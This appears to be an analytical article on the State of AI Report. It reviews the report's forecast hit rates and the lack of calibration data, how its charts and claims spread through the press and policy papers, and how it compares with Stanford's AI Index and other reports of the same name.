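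Other forecasts are less bold and predict that things will stay roughly as they are. The 2018 report predicted that deep learning would "continue to dominate", and the 2023 report predicted that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. The 2024 report predicted that NVIDIA's challengers would do little to weaken its position.

People also disagree about which forecasts were difficult. In 2024, the authors predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on a range of reasoning tests. About three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that did. The authors call this their best forecast by degree of difficulty, but Mowshowitz thought it was an easy prediction.

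Only two of the ten forecasts for 2025 came true in full, so the newsletter article *The Year AI Went Industrial* looks wrong to have dismissed them as mostly "matters of course". Mowshowitz thought they were aggressive, and he got an estimate of about 3.1 correct from the language model GPT-5-Pro. Two is close to that, so the low score is probably due more to harder forecasts than to worse judgment.

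#### Why the forecasts need probabilities

These arguments are hard to settle because the State of AI Report doesn't give a probability for each forecast. The report describes its scorecard as a way to check calibration, but a hit rate can't measure calibration without those probabilities.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches what happens. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should occur. If one person had given each of the 69 forecasts a 90% chance and another had given each a 50% chance, both would have a strict hit rate of 48%, but the first would have been badly overconfident and the second almost perfectly calibrated.

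The Brier score is a common way to measure the difference. It is the average squared gap between each forecast's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower is better. If partials count as events that didn't happen, the first person scores 0.01 on each of the 33 hits and 0.81 on each of the other 36, an average of 0.43. The second person scores 0.25 on every forecast.

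The second person isn't necessarily a good forecaster, since giving everything 50% doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. But the Brier score also rewards people for giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. The authors could start using the score in the next edition by printing a percentage beside each forecast. They couldn't fairly add percentages to the old forecasts, because they already know the outcomes.

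The website invites readers to vote on open forecasts. If the authors kept a record of the votes cast before each result was known, they could at least see whether they forecast better than their readers.

### The data-centre forecast and the nine for 2027

One of the 2025 forecasts was that "datacenter NIMBYism" (local opposition to data centres, from "not in my back yard") would take the US by storm and sway some of the 2026 midterm or governors' elections. The State of AI Report had to grade it by 8 October 2026, before the elections on 3 November. It gave the forecast a partial because opposition had become a major campaign issue but nobody could yet know the effect on the results.

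Before the elections, State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* said the forecast would count as a hit if a campaign advertisement, debate, poll, candidate's platform or later analysis showed that an AI infrastructure project had "materially shaped" a 2026 race. It didn't count the 2025 elections in Virginia and Georgia, where electricity bills and data centres had been central issues, because the forecast named 2026.

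Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in August that Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, ran campaign advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI data hub. The advertisements show that his campaign thought the issue would win votes, but not whether it did, and the original forecast was about swaying elections.

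In late November 2026, the State of AI Report still listed the forecast as a partial and gave the same reason, that the result was unresolved at publication. The 2025 report could have avoided the problem by forecasting an event that fell within its twelve months.

They had made the same mistake before. In 2023 they predicted an investigation into the misuse of a generative AI company's products during the 2024 US election, but they had to grade the forecast in October 2024, a month before the vote. They gave it a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". In the same deck, they gave a miss to the forecast about a $1 billion training run, which also hadn't come true yet.

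The 2026 edition made nine new forecasts, which readers can vote on until the 2027 edition grades them. The strict hit rate for the series will rise to 54% if all nine come true and fall to 42% if none do.

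## How the report spread and who cites it

Anyone can read the State of AI Report without paying or registering. The 2026 edition is a PDF, and Air Street Capital has also offered decks as Google Slides. In 2019 the trade site KDnuggets sent its readers to Benaich and Hogarth's deck on SlideShare, a site for sharing presentations. The report's website still has every edition, along with topic pages whose data readers can download. There is a video presentation for people who don't want to read 244 slides, and *The State of AI Report 2026*, the newsletter version of Benaich's launch essay, includes a 17-minute audio recording (Benaich, 2026). In 2025 Benaich asked subscribers for help "spreading the report far and wide".

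The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence lets people copy, share and adapt the material, even commercially, if they credit the source, link to the licence and note any changes. For example, a consultant could translate the deck and sell the translation. But the licence covers only what Benaich and his firm own, and many of the charts come from other people, who may have different terms.

### Pages for AI systems

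The website also has two pages written for language models. Air Street Capital lets companies train models on the site's public content and asks for attribution "where feasible". This is looser than the Creative Commons licence, which requires attribution.

The longer page has a list of questions and answers, including "What is the best state of AI report?" Air Street Capital answers that its report is "widely considered" the most comprehensive and authoritative independent one, but doesn't say by whom. A chatbot that relied on this page could repeat the publisher's opinion of its own report as if it were general opinion.

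### How one chart travelled

A week after the 2025 edition came out, Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) reprinted five of the report's charts for readers interested in European research policy. It credits three to the State of AI Report and the other two to their original sources, one of which is a study called *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

That chart therefore went from the study to Benaich's deck and then to the news site Science|Business, where the caption doesn't mention the deck. Anyone counting credits to the State of AI Report would miss it. In the text below the chart, though, Science|Business attributed to the report the figures that the US has nine times China's supercomputing capacity and 17 times the EU's.

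Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, covered the same topic in an article for clients and put the American lead over China at eight times. The difference is small, but anyone quoting either number should check it in the study.

### From a newsletter to the business press

The first people to share the report already followed AI. In 2018 Clifford told newsletter readers that all 156 slides were worth reading and highlighted those on public opinion, where "don't know" was almost always the most common answer. KDnuggets reprinted a few slides the next year.

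George Anadiotis, a technology writer, interviewed Benaich and Hogarth about each year's edition for a podcast and for articles on the news site ZDNet. In *The State of AI Report, 2021*, Anadiotis (2021) called this "a valued yearly tradition". Benaich and Hogarth also discussed startup investment, defence and biology in *The AI Revolution is Just Beginning*, an episode of the podcast Exponential View, where Azhar introduced their report as "influential". Harvard Business Review carried the podcast, so the State of AI website lists the episode under the magazine's name, though it is an interview with Benaich and Hogarth rather than an article by the magazine about their findings.

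The larger publications varied widely in how much they used the report. The Economist's long briefing *Huge "foundation models" are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) quoted Hogarth once: "We're building a supercar before we have invented the steering wheel". It called the report "widely read" but did not use its data.

TIME used much more of the report. In *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, Perrigo (2023) summarised the findings on regulation, open-source models and secrecy at AI labs, interviewed Benaich and listed six of the new forecasts. The article went online around midnight at the start of launch day, so Perrigo had presumably seen the deck in advance.

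Kahn (2024) called the report "magisterial" in the Fortune article *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, whose headline came from one of the report's findings. Kahn also reported that GPT-4o's output cost 100 times less per token than GPT-4's had in March 2023, and went through some of Benaich's old and new forecasts.

That article then spread without the deck. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Lead Over Other AI Companies Has Largely Vanished* excerpted a copy on Yahoo and drew 61 comments. Less than a week after Kahn's article, Fudzilla's *OpenAI has lost ground to rivals* (2024) reworded it and reversed one point. Kahn had explained that companies were competing on price because their models had become more alike, but Fudzilla wrote that prices were falling because the models "are differentiated".

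Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* similarly applied a figure from the 2025 practitioner survey to working professionals in general, although it came from 1,183 self-selected respondents.

The website includes an MIT Technology Review article, *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025* (Heaven, 2025), among its "selected citations and media references", but the article doesn't mention the report. It quotes Benaich several times as an investor, and one passage describes how he first doubted that there was a market for Synthesia, a video company he lists among his investments.

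That list has 17 items, including two Bloomberg Opinion columns and seven pieces from the Financial Times. The Financial Times entries have topics, such as "AI markets and geopolitics", instead of headlines. Readers can't tell from the list whether those pieces used the deck or just quoted one of its authors. Perrigo's article isn't on the list, although it used far more of the report than The Economist did.

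Coverage of the 2026 edition includes a summary by PyTorchKR, whose Korean forum had also introduced the 2023 and 2024 editions. It reported the main findings on competition, prices and security, and put a forecast in its headline: "AGI 2027", the last of the new nine. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

### Policy and academic use

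State of AI claims that policymakers and academic researchers cite the report widely, but its list of selected citations includes one policy paper and no government documents or journal articles.

In 2020, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote the Belfer Center policy paper *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* A footnote to its definition of AI cites the 2019 State of AI Report as an overview of the field, but the paper takes no data from the report.

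Allison and Schmidt wrote that China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the US in 2018, and warned only that not all patents are equal. They could have made that warning much stronger by citing the figures on lapsed Chinese patents in the 2019 State of AI Report.

A footnote like this shows that two prominent authors knew of the report and thought it a suitable introduction, but not that it influenced their argument, let alone government policy.

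### "The most widely read and trusted"

On its About page, State of AI calls the report the most widely read and trusted "independent, annual report" on global progress in AI. On the 2026 launch page, Benaich calls it the most widely read and trusted "analysis of key developments in AI", a much broader claim that would put it ahead of every newspaper and newsletter that covers the subject.

Benaich has published no count of readers, downloads or citations to support either version. Air Street Capital's *2025 Year in Review* gives the closest figure, over half a million views of Air Street Press for the year, up almost 50%. But that number covers all the essays and newsletters on Air Street Press, and one person can account for many views. Air Street Capital wrote only that the report itself had reached "an even broader audience than in prior years".

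A full count would be difficult because people can share the PDF privately and other sites host complete copies of the 2024 and 2025 reports. Benaich could still publish the number of downloads from his own site, which would give a minimum.

Even then, supporting the word "most" would require similar figures for other reports, and supporting "trusted" would require a survey of readers. The report clearly has a large audience for a slide deck of this length, but it is unknown whether that audience is the largest.

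### Stanford's AI Index

The obvious rival, the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes similar claims about itself. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes the series as "one of the most authoritative resources" on AI, says it has been referenced in "hundreds of academic papers", and also uses the word "independent".

| | State of AI Report | AI Index |
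|---|---|---|
| First edition | 2018 | 2017 |
| Editions up to 2026 | 9 | 9 |
| Years without an edition | None | 2020 |
| Usual time of year | October | Spring |
| Who is in charge | Benaich and his venture capital firm | A steering committee from universities and industry |
| Length in 2025 | 313 slides | 434 pages |

The page count comes from Tech Brew's *Here are 3 big takeaways from Stanford's AI Index report* (2025). The 2026 AI Index also has more than 400 pages.

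Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters, including separate ones on medicine, education and public opinion, but none devoted to forecasts. It comes with its data and a Chinese translation. It is probably the better starting point for a long series of comparable figures, while the State of AI Report is better for one informed person's view of what mattered in the past year.

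The State of AI Report and Stanford HAI can also give very different numbers for what looks like the same thing. The 2025 State of AI deck put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion for the year so far, Science|Business reported. A Stanford HAI chart puts US AI investment at $285.88 billion for all of 2025. The missing months explain some of the gap, but the two teams probably also counted different deals.

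#### The longest continuous record?

Air Street Capital calls its report "the longest continuous independent record of AI progress". The AI Index is a year older, so the claim depends on the word "continuous".

The AI Index skipped 2020. The list of past reports in Stanford HAI's *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018) goes straight from 2019 to 2021, and the 2024 edition is called the seventh, which is correct only if there was no 2020 edition. The State of AI Report therefore has the longer unbroken run of the two.

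This advantage is rather technical, because both reports have had a gap of about fifteen months between editions. Stanford released its 2019 report that December and the next one in March 2021, so it skipped 2020. Benaich and Hogarth's gap came when they moved their report from June to October, and it did not skip a calendar year.

### Other reports with the same name

Benaich's firm also calls its report the original "State of AI" report. The best-known other user of the name, the consulting firm McKinsey, began calling its yearly survey "The state of AI" later, in 2020. But the phrase is so ordinary that it would be hard to prove nobody had used it for a report before June 2018.

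Because the two reports share a name, readers can easily confuse them. McKinsey asks people at companies how their organisations use AI, so many of its percentages are shares of organisations, while Benaich's survey asks individuals about their own use. A citation of "State of AI 2025" with no author could mean either, so a reader could end up looking for a figure in the wrong report.

Investors keep publishing similar reports. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), subtitled "The State of Enterprise AI", came out less than four weeks after Benaich's ninth edition. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has the same kind of conflict of interest as Benaich. Axios' *AI models' supersonic progress, in 120 slides* (2025) covered Innovation Endeavors' slide deck on the state of AI models. Schmidt co-founded Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm.

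### Why people use it

Of the report's features, the forecasts have the clearest evidence of helping it spread. Perrigo listed six and Gilbert + Tobin five. They are short enough to quote in full, and they give journalists a reason to return to the report. Kahn, for example, promised to check a year later whether Benaich's predictions had come true.

The regular launch also seems to help the report spread. Anadiotis released the 2021 interview two days after that year's edition, and Kahn's article came five days after the 2024 one. October isn't necessarily better than other months, since the June editions also found readers.

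The deck covers so many topics that people with different interests can each find something in it. Science|Business used its comparisons between Europe, the US and China, while Gilbert + Tobin used its figures on company revenue and online shopping.

Because the report is free to reuse, people can easily reprint its charts and host whole copies. This explains less of the press coverage, since reporters don't need a licence to quote a figure. The AI Index is also free to read.

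It is harder to judge how much the early start helped. Allison and Schmidt had fewer overviews of AI to cite in 2020 than they would now. But the AI Index had started earlier, and Benaich and Hogarth were well connected from the beginning. Some of the coverage is more about them than their slides. The Economist wanted a quote from Hogarth, and Heaven wanted an investor's view.
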